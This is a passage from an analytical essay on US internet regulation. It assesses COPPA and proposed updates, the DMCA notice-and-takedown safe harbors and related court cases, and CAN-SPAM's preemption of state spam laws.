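Like many other companies, Facebook responded to COPPA by banning children under 13. The law does not require such a ban, but a ban costs less than collecting and checking parents' permission. In *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai, Schultz and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 1,007 American parents with children aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 percent said the child had a Facebook account, and about three quarters of those parents had helped create it.

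The survey relied on what parents were willing to admit, and it covered one website in one year. One co-author, danah boyd, worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in privacy regulation. But parents had little reason to falsely claim they had helped a child break the rules, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower. Many parents evidently wanted to decide for themselves, as Congress intended, but the easiest way to do so was to enter a false birth date, which also ended their child's legal protection.

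The second large study looked at services openly meant for children, which COPPA covers whether or not the operator actually knows a user's age. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 free children's Android apps on modified phones that recorded what data each app sent and to whom. A program tapped the screen at random, so no parent could have given consent. About 57 percent of the apps potentially violated COPPA.

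The most blatant violations were fairly rare, with just under 5 percent of the apps sending out location or contact details without consent. About 19 percent sent identifiers or other personal information to outside companies whose terms prohibited their software in children's apps, and 40 percent sent personal information without reasonable security. Some of these practices may not have been violations, because a test like this cannot show what the recipient did with the data, and some uses of an identifier are legal. Even so, five years after the FTC had extended the rule to cookies and advertising networks, many companies seem to have largely ignored it.

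### Enforcement, and what it cost

COPPA has no private right of action, so enforcement depended on a few government cases a year. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York over YouTube, which had tracked viewers of channels aimed at children and used the data to sell personalized advertising. YouTube had told an advertising firm that it had no users under 13, while telling the toy company Mattel that it was a leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11.

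The case depended on the 2013 revision, because before then the identifiers alone would not have counted as personal information. The payment was less than half a day's revenue for Google's parent company, and two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement too weak. The settlement's other terms mattered more, because they required YouTube to make channel owners say whether their videos were for children. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on those that were.

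In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) compared children's channels with others before and after the change, using a sample of 5,066 leading American channels. Children's channels produced 13 percent less content, and some moved toward videos for older audiences. Views of children's channels fell by 22 percent, and the remaining audience became more concentrated on the largest channels.

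These losses fell more on independent producers than on Google. The study could not measure whether children lost anything worth watching, or how much they gained from less tracking. YouTube turned off comments and some other features on children's videos at the same time, so the loss of personalized advertising may not explain the whole decline.

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million for collecting children's data without telling their parents or getting the parents' consent. It was the largest penalty the FTC had ever obtained for breaking one of its rules. The settlement also required Epic to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. COPPA did not cover teenagers, so the FTC had to rely on its general power over unfair business practices for that part.

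Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over children's voice recordings that its Alexa assistant had kept. Disney agreed in 2025 to pay $10 million for failing to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children. States have also used their own COPPA powers, most visibly in the case that Meta settled in August 2026.

### "Inconsistent" state law

COPPA's preemption clause bars states from imposing liability for covered activities that is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under the federal law. This could mean that states may not contradict COPPA, or that they may not provide any remedy Congress chose to leave out, such as a lawsuit by a parent.

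After the YouTube settlement, children and their parents tested the clause by suing Google and the owners of several channels, including Hasbro and Cartoon Network, under the privacy and consumer laws of several states. A federal trial judge dismissed the case because Congress had given enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Jones v. Google* (2023), holding that a state law that forbids the same conduct as COPPA is not "inconsistent" with it, even if the state law adds a remedy. The FTC filed a brief supporting that reading. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $30 million to settle.

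The ruling gave families in many states something close to the private right of action that Congress had left out of COPPA. It did not directly settle whether a state may require more than COPPA does for children under 13. States have a good argument that their laws for teenagers cannot conflict with COPPA, because it does not regulate the collection of teenagers' data.

States have acted on that argument. A 2018 California law forbids businesses to sell the data of anyone under 16 without permission, which children can give themselves from age 13. Under New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, a business that knows a user is between 13 and 17 can process only the data it strictly needs, unless the user agrees to more. For children under 13, the law refers businesses to COPPA.

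California went further in 2022 with a law on the design of websites minors are likely to use, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023 on free speech grounds. The First Amendment has been a bigger obstacle than COPPA to state laws of this kind, and it would also apply to a federal law.

### COPPA 2.0

Markey, now a senator, has been trying to update the law since 2011. His current bill, COPPA 2.0, would extend it to teenagers, who would give their own consent, and ban advertising targeted at individual minors. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass an earlier version together with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), but the House did not vote on the package before that Congress ended.

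The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 again by unanimous consent on March 5, 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Markey urged the House to accept it instead of a "weaker partisan version". The House did not take it up. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* record, the bill arrived on March 16 and was held at the desk without going to a committee.

House leaders instead wrote their own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined versions of COPPA 2.0 and KOSA with about a dozen other bills on subjects from video games to AI chatbots. It passed on June 29, 267 to 117. The two versions of COPPA 2.0 are closer to each other than to current law.

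| | COPPA now | Senate bill, March 2026 | House bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent must consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Teenager must consent | No rule | 13 to 16 | 14 to 17 |
| Company's knowledge of age | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances | Actual knowledge, or "should have known" |
| Advertising targeted at an individual minor | Needs a parent's consent | Banned | Banned |
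| Stricter state laws | No clear answer in the text | Expressly allowed | Expressly allowed |

Under either bill, the gaming forum could no longer rely on the 11-year-old's false birth date if the rest of her profile made her age obvious. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026), an earlier House version would have applied a stricter test only to large platforms, and only where they had willfully disregarded signs of a user's age. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), to prove willful disregard the government would probably have to show that the company believed a user was likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out, while to prove that the company "should have known" it would only have to show that a reasonably diligent company would have found out.

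The broader test creates a privacy risk. Joe Mullin of EFF warned that companies would have to collect more information about everyone's age, perhaps through passports, driver's licenses or face scans, to know which users the law covers. The Senate's COPPA 2.0 would not require age checks, and it would instruct enforcers to consider all the circumstances. Those provisions would help a careful company defend itself, but it may still decide that checking identification is safer.

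### A floor that some states distrust

Preemption divided the House for months. Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee voted against the KIDS Act in March, arguing that it would displace too many state laws without setting a good enough federal standard. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to let states pass stricter laws and added the privacy provisions. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quoted Pallone calling the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". Parker Poe's *How the KIDS Act Debate Signals Where Privacy Law Is Heading* (2026) concluded that the children's privacy laws of California and New York would stay in effect.

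Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. They have some reason to worry, because the bill would still override state laws that conflict with it, and the Congressional Research Service points out that courts can find a conflict where a state law is merely an obstacle to what Congress wanted. A state law giving parents more control than the federal one would probably survive, but a law forbidding game companies to limit purchases probably would not, because the bill would require such limits in some cases.

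Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, argued that social media companies could use the House bill to get lawsuits like the ones they lost in New Mexico and California thrown out. On its face the bill does not allow this, because it expressly preserves state contract, injury and product liability law. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that the bill's version of KOSA disclaims any "duty of care", a general obligation to design products to prevent specified harms to minors. Defense lawyers would probably cite that disclaimer, and courts could take years to settle what it means, as they took almost four years in *Jones* to settle what "inconsistent" meant.

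The House and Senate disagree mainly over the duty of care. The Senate's KOSA includes one, covering harms such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that the industry liked neither bill but seemed to prefer the House one. Free speech groups oppose the Senate's duty of care because platforms might delete lawful discussion of topics such as depression to avoid being sued.

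Guthrie called the House bill "an important milestone — not a finish line". Cantwell had answered this kind of argument before the vote, saying that senators would not let "bad legislation with a good title" pass and let people think the problem had been solved. Both were predicting how Congress behaves after it passes a modest law, and Cantwell was willing to delay children's protections because of her prediction.

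After a Senate committee approved KOSA in August, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on October 9 that the chambers had not agreed and that members of each called the duty of care a red line. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age of 16 for social media after the November elections. In September, a House committee had weakened an earlier bill of hers from a ban to a requirement that parents consent before platforms process the data of users under 16. This requirement comes close to restoring, in a stricter form, the role for teenagers' parents that Congress dropped in 1998.

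The talks also involve AI law. The House left out a general ban on state AI laws, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's main sponsor, has worked with the White House on a package that would pair KOSA with preemption of some of those laws. Zweifel-Keegan suggests in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the House leaders expected White House support, possibly in exchange for backing AI preemption later. All of these bills face the same January deadline as the Section 230 repeal bill.

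### COPPA and the three questions

The FTC substantially strengthened its COPPA rule in 2013 and again in 2025. The Ninth Circuit also helped by letting families sue under state law. Congress has not strengthened the statute in 28 years, although the Senate has voted to do so twice. The FTC's changes helped only children the law already covered, and only where the FTC or a state was willing to bring cases.

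The weak terms of 1998 became lasting defaults. Congress considered bills that year with a broader knowledge test and some protection for teenagers, but it enacted weaker versions, which still govern. Companies also adopted the law's age line of 13 as their minimum age for membership. It is unclear whether teenagers lost by being left out, since the 1998 proposal would have given control to their parents. The knowledge test is easier to criticize, because it gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are.

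COPPA has done little to block stricter state laws. Its preemption clause gave companies an argument against lawsuits for 25 years, until *Jones* removed most of that argument in the western states. California and New York have also passed laws covering teenagers.

There is little evidence that COPPA politically blocked later legislation. Markey did not start on an update until 2011, which may mean that the first law had eased the pressure to act, or only that most parents were not yet worried about social media. Since then, bills have stalled over the duty of care, free speech and preemption. Opponents have rarely argued that COPPA is enough, and supporters have sought to amend it.

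## The DMCA safe harbors (1998): notice and takedown

Section 230 does not cover copyright. In October 1998, a week after COPPA, Congress enacted the DMCA, which applied to pirated songs, films and photographs something close to the newsstand rule that *Zeran* had just rejected for libel.

### A bargain between two industries

In the mid-1990s internet companies could not tell how much their customers' copying might cost them. In 1993 a federal court in Florida held that the operator of a small bulletin board had infringed Playboy's copyrights because subscribers had uploaded its photographs, even though he said he had not known about them. In 1995 a California court held that an access provider did not infringe merely because its machines copied files automatically, but that it might be liable if it ignored a complaint. The same year, a Clinton administration task force advised against any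 special protection for providers.

Film and record companies also wanted Congress to ban tools that break copy protection. Phone and internet companies pressed for limits on their liability in the same bill, and after months of negotiation the Senate passed its version 99 to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the result as a "grand bargain" in which providers got shelter from most liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners. Hardly anyone uploaded videos in 1998, so uploaders had no comparable lobby.

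### What section 512 requires

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects four activities: carrying other people's data across a network, caching (keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery), hosting what users store, and linking to other sites, as a search engine does. A company has to qualify separately for each. Access providers do not have to take anything down because the copying is already over by the time anyone complains (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

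A host such as YouTube must register an agent to receive complaints. It loses its protection if it does not act quickly once it knows that particular material infringes, or knows of facts that make the infringement apparent (lawyers call the latter "red flag" knowledge). It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. When a copyright owner sends a proper notice, the host must remove the material "expeditiously", which the statute does not define.

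Every provider needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", which the statute does not define either. But no provider has to monitor its service or look for infringement. A provider that fails to meet the conditions loses the safe harbor but does not automatically become liable, so the copyright owner still has to win an ordinary infringement case.

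### One video, from complaint to restoration

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second YouTube video of her toddler dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music, which managed the rights to Prince's songs, had assigned an employee to look for them on YouTube. In early June the company sent YouTube a notice that listed Lenz's video and more than 200 others.

A valid notice identifies the work and the offending copy, gives contact details, and states the sender's good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. YouTube removed the video and emailed Lenz on June 5. It had little reason to ask whether Universal was right, because section 512 also protects a host from a user's lawsuit over a good-faith removal.

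Lenz sent a counter-notice two days later. Universal objected that she had not made her statement under penalty of perjury, as the law requires. She found a lawyer who would work for free and sent a correct counter-notice on June 27. YouTube then had to forward it to Universal and restore the video between 10 and 14 business days later, unless Universal sued her first. Universal did not sue, and the video came back in mid-July, about six weeks after YouTube removed it.

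A delay that did little harm to a home video can ruin a political advertisement. In October 2008 John McCain's presidential campaign complained that YouTube had removed its videos after television networks objected to short news clips in them. The election was a few weeks away, and the waiting period alone would have used up much of the remaining time.

The two sides also take unequal risks. To contest a removal, an uploader must swear under penalty of perjury that it was a mistake, give a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The complainant swears only to having authority to act for a copyright owner. The statute lets a user sue over a notice that "knowingly materially misrepresents" infringement, and Lenz sued. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is fair, and so permitted without the owner's consent, before sending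 a notice. But it also held that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, eleven years after the notice, and few users will go to that trouble.

### The clause that waited for an agreement

Congress also provided in section 512 for technical tools that could work better than individual complaints. To keep any of the safe harbors, a provider must accommodate "standard technical measures", which copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A digital fingerprint that lets a host recognize a song would be an example. Section 512 does not require providers to monitor for infringement except as part of these measures, so an agreed standard could have required hosts to scan uploads.

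A tool qualifies only if copyright owners and providers developed it by "broad consensus" in an open, voluntary, multi-industry process. It must also be available to everyone on reasonable terms and impose no substantial costs on providers. In 2020 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, reported that no tool had met this definition in 22 years. It consulted the industries again in 2021 and 2022 without finding one.

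Much of the failure stems from the statute itself, which sets no deadline, appoints nobody to run the talks and provides no fallback if they fail. The clause requires nothing of providers until a standard exists, so a provider that helps write one is helping to create a new duty for itself. Copyright owners had more to gain, but their needs differ, since fingerprinting works much better on a recorded song than on a photograph or a paragraph of text. By the time matching tools worked well, individual companies owned them and had little reason to share them with competitors.

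Providers would have had a reason to negotiate if Congress had told an agency to pick a standard after, say, five years without agreement. The FTC used its power under COPPA to extend the law to cookies and face scans, but no agency had similar power over section 512. In 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy proposed letting the Librarian of Congress designate technical measures that providers would have to accommodate. Critics called the bill a government filtering mandate, and it never reached a vote.

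### Ten billion requests

Section 512's drafters pictured a person finding an infringing copy and writing to a website about it. For a study published in 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter could collect fewer than a thousand notices, most of them received by Google since 2002. In six months of 2013, copyright owners asked Google to remove 108 million links from its search results. By late 2024, the total number of links they had asked it to remove had passed 10 billion. One notice can list many links, so the 2006 count of notices is not strictly comparable with the later counts of links, but the difference in counting can't explain a gap that large.

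People cannot write or read notices in such numbers, so software now does most of the writing and reading. To test how well it works, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), took a random sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests and had reviewers compare each one with the work and the page it named. About 4 percent targeted material that plainly was not the work in question, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months. In all, 28 percent raised some clear doubt about their validity, for example because the notice was too vague or the material might have been fair use.

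A doubtful request is one that a person should have checked, so the second figure includes many that would have proved valid. The sample also covered only Google's search engine, where the largest senders dominate. In a separate sample from Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses send more of the notices, 70 percent of requests were doubtful. But one person sent more than half of the requests in that sample, and without that sender the doubtful share fell to a little over a third. Automated senders more often misidentified the work, while smaller senders more often made a weak legal claim.

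Urban and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed providers and copyright owners. Many smaller hosts still received a few notices and read them. Some of the largest companies went further than the statute requires by filtering uploads. Providers said counter-notices, the safeguard Lenz used, were rare, so they do little to correct errors in bulk.

The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID, introduced in 2007. Owners of large catalogs supply their recordings, and the system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or, as most choose to do, run advertisements on it and collect the money. YouTube said it had paid owners $9 billion this way by the end of 2022.

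In the first half of 2021, Content ID produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them but won 60 percent of those disputes, overturning about 2.2 million claims. Most uploaders who did not object probably had no case, although some may have been afraid to argue. Section 512 sets no rules for these disputes because YouTube runs the system by private agreement. Congress had hoped for a standard that anyone could use, but YouTube, the largest platform, built a system that serves itself and the largest copyright owners.

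### How courts read the knowledge test

A lawsuit against YouTube also shaped the law. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued the company in 2007 for $1 billion over roughly 79,000 clips. Some YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of viewing on the site involved copyrighted material. Viacom argued that these estimates gave YouTube "red flag" knowledge even if it did not know which clips were unlawful.

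In 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that a host does not have to act until it knows of specific infringing material. As Ochoa explains, the court reasoned that if general awareness were enough, a host could protect itself only by searching its site, which section 512 does not require. The court also held that the power to delete a video does not by itself amount to the "right and ability to control" infringement, since every host that obeys takedown notices has that power. YouTube won again in the trial court, and the companies settled in 2014.

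This reading is consistent with the ban on compulsory monitoring, but it leaves very few cases for the "red flag" test to cover, because a host that knows a specific clip is infringing usually has actual knowledge already. It also protects hosts that are generally ignorant of infringement, much as COPPA's actual-knowledge test protects a site that never asks how old its users are.

### "Tilted askew"

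The Copyright Office agreed with the copyright owners. In May 2020, after a study of several years, it reported that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew" in favor of providers (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*, 2020). The Office blamed courts for extending the safe harbor too readily, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020).

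The U.S. Copyright Office nevertheless recommended no wholesale change. It listed twelve areas that Congress or the industries could adjust, and soon afterwards told Congress that it probably could not address all twelve. The Office's first priority was a clearer line between actual and red flag knowledge, which would have undone part of *Viacom*.

The evidence for the imbalance was thin. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System* reported that the Office took the almost uniform dissatisfaction of one of the two main groups as a sign that the law was missing some of its aims. But a group that wants better terms will say it is dissatisfied whether or not the law works. The Office also relied on the "whack-a-mole" problem, in which a file reappears as soon as a host removes it. That complaint is stronger, because the statute makes the owner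 send a new notice for each new copy, and a musician without a legal department cannot keep up. Repeated anecdotes can establish that the problem exists, but they are little help in estimating how many sales are lost to it.

Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) objected that the Copyright Office had weighed the interests of providers against those of copyright owners and left out the public, and EFF made a similar complaint. The Office had received about 92,000 comments, but Nova Southeastern University (2020) suggested that bots may have sent most of them, so their number was poor evidence of public opinion.

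### A stricter rule in Europe

Authors Alliance (2020), a group that represents writers, reported that the American music industry's main request was "notice and staydown", which would require a host to keep new copies of a work off its site once the owner had identified it. Tillis circulated a draft bill along those lines in December 2020 but never introduced it.

The European Union had already adopted such a rule. Hosts there had followed a version of notice and takedown since 2000. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive treats large sites that share users' uploads as if the sites themselves were using the works, so they need licenses. A site without a license is liable unless it made its "best efforts" to get one, to block works that owners had identified in advance, and to stop removed material from returning. Young services with small revenues have lighter duties.

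Article 17 also requires governments to protect quotation, criticism and parody, and it gives users the right to have a person review their complaints. Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the filtering duties as a threat to free expression. The court upheld them in 2022, accepting that large sites would have to use filters but requiring that the filters let lawful uploads through. No one has shown that software can reliably tell a parody from a copy, and several countries wrote the rule into national law late and in different ways, so the results are hard to judge. Still, the EU replaced its rule for the largest sites after 19 years, while the DMCA's safe harbor text is now 28 years old.

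### *Cox* and the value of a safe harbor

A safe harbor matters only to a company that would otherwise be liable. In 2018 Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet access provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers it knew to be pirates. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies had sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices. Cox warned and suspended customers, but it closed only 32 accounts for infringement while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out its policy on repeat infringers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

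In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing nothing is not enough. Sony argued that Congress would not have offered protection to providers that cut off repeat infringers unless providers that didn't could be held liable. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability of its own.

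Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Cox's own lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the provision would do nothing under such a rule. Jones Day (2026) reported that two weeks after the ruling, the Court set aside a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas provider.

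Sotomayor is persuasive about access providers, which can now ignore notices at little risk. But Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown systems, because *Cox* did not change two other forms of liability. A host may infringe directly by storing and displaying a file, and it may be liable if it profits from infringement it could stop. Neither claim requires proof of intent, and the safe harbor protects against both.

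In 1998, Congress chose to reward service providers for cooperating instead of requiring cooperation. For access providers, the reward was protection from liability under a rule that judges had made, and judges have since taken away most of that rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could define secondary copyright liability in the statute or make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory.

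### Blocking foreign sites

Takedown notices have never worked well against sites whose operators live abroad and ignore them. Section 512 already lets a court order an access provider to block a foreign site, but copyright owners have seldom tried it. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), introduced in 2011, would have gone much further, but congressional leaders shelved it in January 2012 after Wikipedia and other sites blacked out their pages in protest. For more than a decade afterwards, few members of Congress wanted to take up the subject.

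Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and a leading opponent of SOPA, reopened the site-blocking debate in January 2025 with a narrower bill. In September 2026 she and a bipartisan group of senators and representatives introduced a successor, the DEFEND IP Act. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) argues that earlier efforts failed because they lacked due process and threatened free speech, and promises that every blocking order would have to come from an American court. That same month, Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced a rival bill, the American Copyright Protection Act.

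Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* compares Issa's and Lofgren's bills. Issa's covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, and applies to sites with "only limited" commercial purposes besides infringement. Lofgren's excludes VPNs and applies only to sites with "no" other significant commercial purpose. Under Issa's bill, a lawful site blocked through a copyright owner's error could receive up to $250,000, while Lofgren's provides no compensation.

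Trendacosta's *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name* (2026), written for EFF, opposed the DEFEND IP Act. Critics have a fair point about the missing compensation, since a copyright owner that risks nothing has less reason to check its list. Neither bill would fix the main defects of notice and takedown, though lawmakers and witnesses at a June hearing repeatedly called for an update to the DMCA, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Both bills also face the January deadline.

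### Judging the bargain of 1998

Neither Congress, the Copyright Office nor the courts have meaningfully strengthened section 512. Congress amended it in 1999 and 2010, but only to tidy headings and drop a requirement about paper copies. The Copyright Office can run the directory of agents but cannot revise the duties. Courts have mostly read the text in favor of providers. *Lenz* gave users a right that is hard to enforce, and the one firm application of the repeat-infringer rule, against Cox, lost its practical effect in 2026. A separate 2020 law created a small-claims board that can hear disputes over false notices, but defendants may decline to take part.

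**The weak rule partly became the default.** The stricter option in 1998, which the Clinton task force advised, was to leave providers exposed to ordinary copyright liability. Congress was probably right to reject it, since few companies could have hosted the public's uploads on those terms. Section 512 also requires more of hosts than Section 230 does, and Congress reused notice and takedown in the Take It Down Act in 2025. The technical-measures clause is a much clearer failure. It left the hard question to an agreement that one side had no reason to reach, and the resulting gap remains after several generations of technology.

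Section 512 blocked few state laws because federal copyright law already excluded them. States therefore could not test a staydown rule or a faster counter-notice process and show Congress the results. The exception was sound recordings made before 1972, which state law still protected. A New York appeals court held in 2013 that the safe harbor did not cover these recordings, which exposed hosts to greater liability for them. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2016, and in 2018 Congress brought the recordings under federal rules, including section 512.

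The evidence of political blocking is better for the DMCA than for Section 230 or COPPA. In November 2011 Google, Facebook and seven other internet companies wrote to Congress against SOPA, and one of their main arguments was that it would undermine the effective system the DMCA had created. They had other good arguments, and the public protest probably mattered more than the letter. But the companies used the modest law of 1998 as a reason to reject a stronger one, and they had not helped to negotiate either its missing standard or its replacement.

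## CAN-SPAM (2003): commercial email

The states had barely begun to regulate the internet when Congress legislated on user posts, children's data and online copyright, but by 2003 they were already regulating junk email. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, counted 36 states with spam laws. Smith (2006), in *Spam*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, listed 38, adding Georgia and Utah. California's new law, the strictest, required advertisers to get permission before sending email and was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and preempted that requirement before it could apply.

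### The race with California

Spam grew because sending it costs almost nothing. According to Smith, one bulk emailer told an FTC forum that he could make a profit even if fewer than one recipient in a million responded. The filtering company Brightmail classed 8 percent of all email as spam in January 2001 and 65 percent in July 2004. In a random sample of 1,000 spam messages that the FTC examined in 2003, two thirds showed signs of a false sender, a false subject line or false claims in the text.

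The Direct Marketing Association, marketers' main trade group, at first argued for self-regulation instead of a law. In January 2000 it set up a list that consumers could join to stop its members' email. In October 2002 it agreed with critics that this was not enough, since most spam came from companies outside the association. It began asking Congress for a law because fraud was ruining email as a sales tool.

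In September 2003 California gave the industry a more urgent reason by banning unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had consented or already had a business relationship with the advertiser. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a national marketer could not easily have followed the rule for Californians alone.

On October 22, 2003, the Senate voted 97 to 0 for a bill by Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden, the co-author of Section 230. The House passed an amended version 392 to 5 on November 21, both chambers approved the final changes without a recorded vote, and President George W. Bush signed the bill on December 16. A law firm's note to companies, FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, said the Act "garnered so much industry support" because it overrode state laws, including California's. Car makers had sought national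 emission standards in the 1960s for much the same reason.

America Online and Bill Gates praised the new law. So did Scott Richter, the head of a Colorado bulk-email company, who was relieved that it would override California's law. Microsoft and New York's attorney general sued him for spamming that December. The association of state attorneys general had opposed the bill because of its loopholes and demanding standards of proof, and eight consumer groups had asked for an opt-in rule. Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said that the Act "doesn't can spam. It legalizes it". Even some supporters, including Senator John McCain, did not expect it to make much difference.

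### What a sender must do

CAN-SPAM covers any email whose main purpose is to advertise a product or service, even a single message. The sender must give accurate routing information and a subject line that does not mislead. The message must identify itself as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a working way to opt out, and the sender must honor opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act also bans some common spamming methods, such as using software to collect addresses from websites or sending mail through hijacked computers. The worst forgeries can be punished by up to five years in prison.

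The FTC, other federal regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators. Recipients cannot, although Congress had let people sue over junk faxes since 1991.

Each opt-out applies to one sender, so a person whose address reaches 300 advertisers has to opt out 300 times, and each advertiser may send her at least one message before she can object. In 2003 opting out was also risky, because some spammers used the replies to confirm that an address was in use and then sold it. Smith notes that recipients had almost no way to tell a genuine opt-out link from a trap. The right to opt out was therefore most useful against the companies that bothered people least.

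### One mailing to a million Californians

Suppose a vitamin company buys the email addresses of a million Californians who have never dealt with it and sends them all the same advertisement. The advertisement's claims are true, the sender's name is real, and the message includes a postal address and a working unsubscribe link.

California's law would have made that mailing illegal. It let recipients, email providers and the state attorney general sue for fixed damages of $1,000 a message, plus actual damages and legal fees (Justia, *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 17529-17529.9 E-mail Advertisers*, 2005). But it capped the fixed damages at $1 million per "incident", meaning one transmission of much the same content to any number of people. The mailing would therefore cost the company a dollar per recipient, or $1 million instead of $1 billion.

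If the company proved that it had careful procedures to prevent such mail, a court would have had to reduce the damages to $100 a message, capped at $100,000 in total. A single mistake would not have ruined a large business, but a company that sent a different unsolicited advertisement every week could have owed up to $52 million a year.

Under CAN-SPAM the same mailing is legal and the company owes nothing. It breaks the law only if, say, 20,000 people opt out and it emails them again a month later. Those people still can't sue, but California's attorney general could seek up to $250 per message, or $5 million. According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7706*, the Act caps such an award at $2 million, though a court can triple it in serious cases.

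The FTC (2025) raised its maximum civil penalty to $53,088 per violation, and each unlawful email can count as a violation. In practice, the agency has settled for far less than the law allows.

### "Falsity or deception"

CAN-SPAM displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" the use of email to send commercial messages, except to the extent that the law prohibits "falsity or deception in any portion of a commercial electronic mail message". State laws that are not specific to email, such as those on trespass and contracts, also survive. Ford sorted the state laws by what they required and analyzed how CAN-SPAM affected each kind.

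| What state law required or banned | States | Under CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before any advertisement | 2 | Displaced |
| A way to opt out | 21 | Displaced by the federal opt-out |
| A label, such as "ADV", in the subject line | 22 | Displaced |
| The sender's contact details | 15 | Displaced by the federal address rule |
| False routing, subject lines or domain names | 32 | Survives |
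| Breaking an internet provider's own rules on spam | 9 | Survives |

Delaware was the other state that required consent. Some state opt-out rules were stronger than the federal one, so CAN-SPAM weakened the law even in states that had also chosen opt-out.

Ford argued that courts should read the exception for deception broadly, since no honest marketer needs to deceive anyone. He also argued that a state could keep its own remedies for deceptive email, including lawsuits by recipients. Congress had worried that marketers could not obey conflicting state rules, but a harsher penalty for lying does not change what an honest company has to do. Meanwhile, some software firms were telling customers that the Act had superseded every state email law. The belief persisted, and CompliancePoint, a compliance company, later rebutted it in *Beyond CAN-SPAM*.

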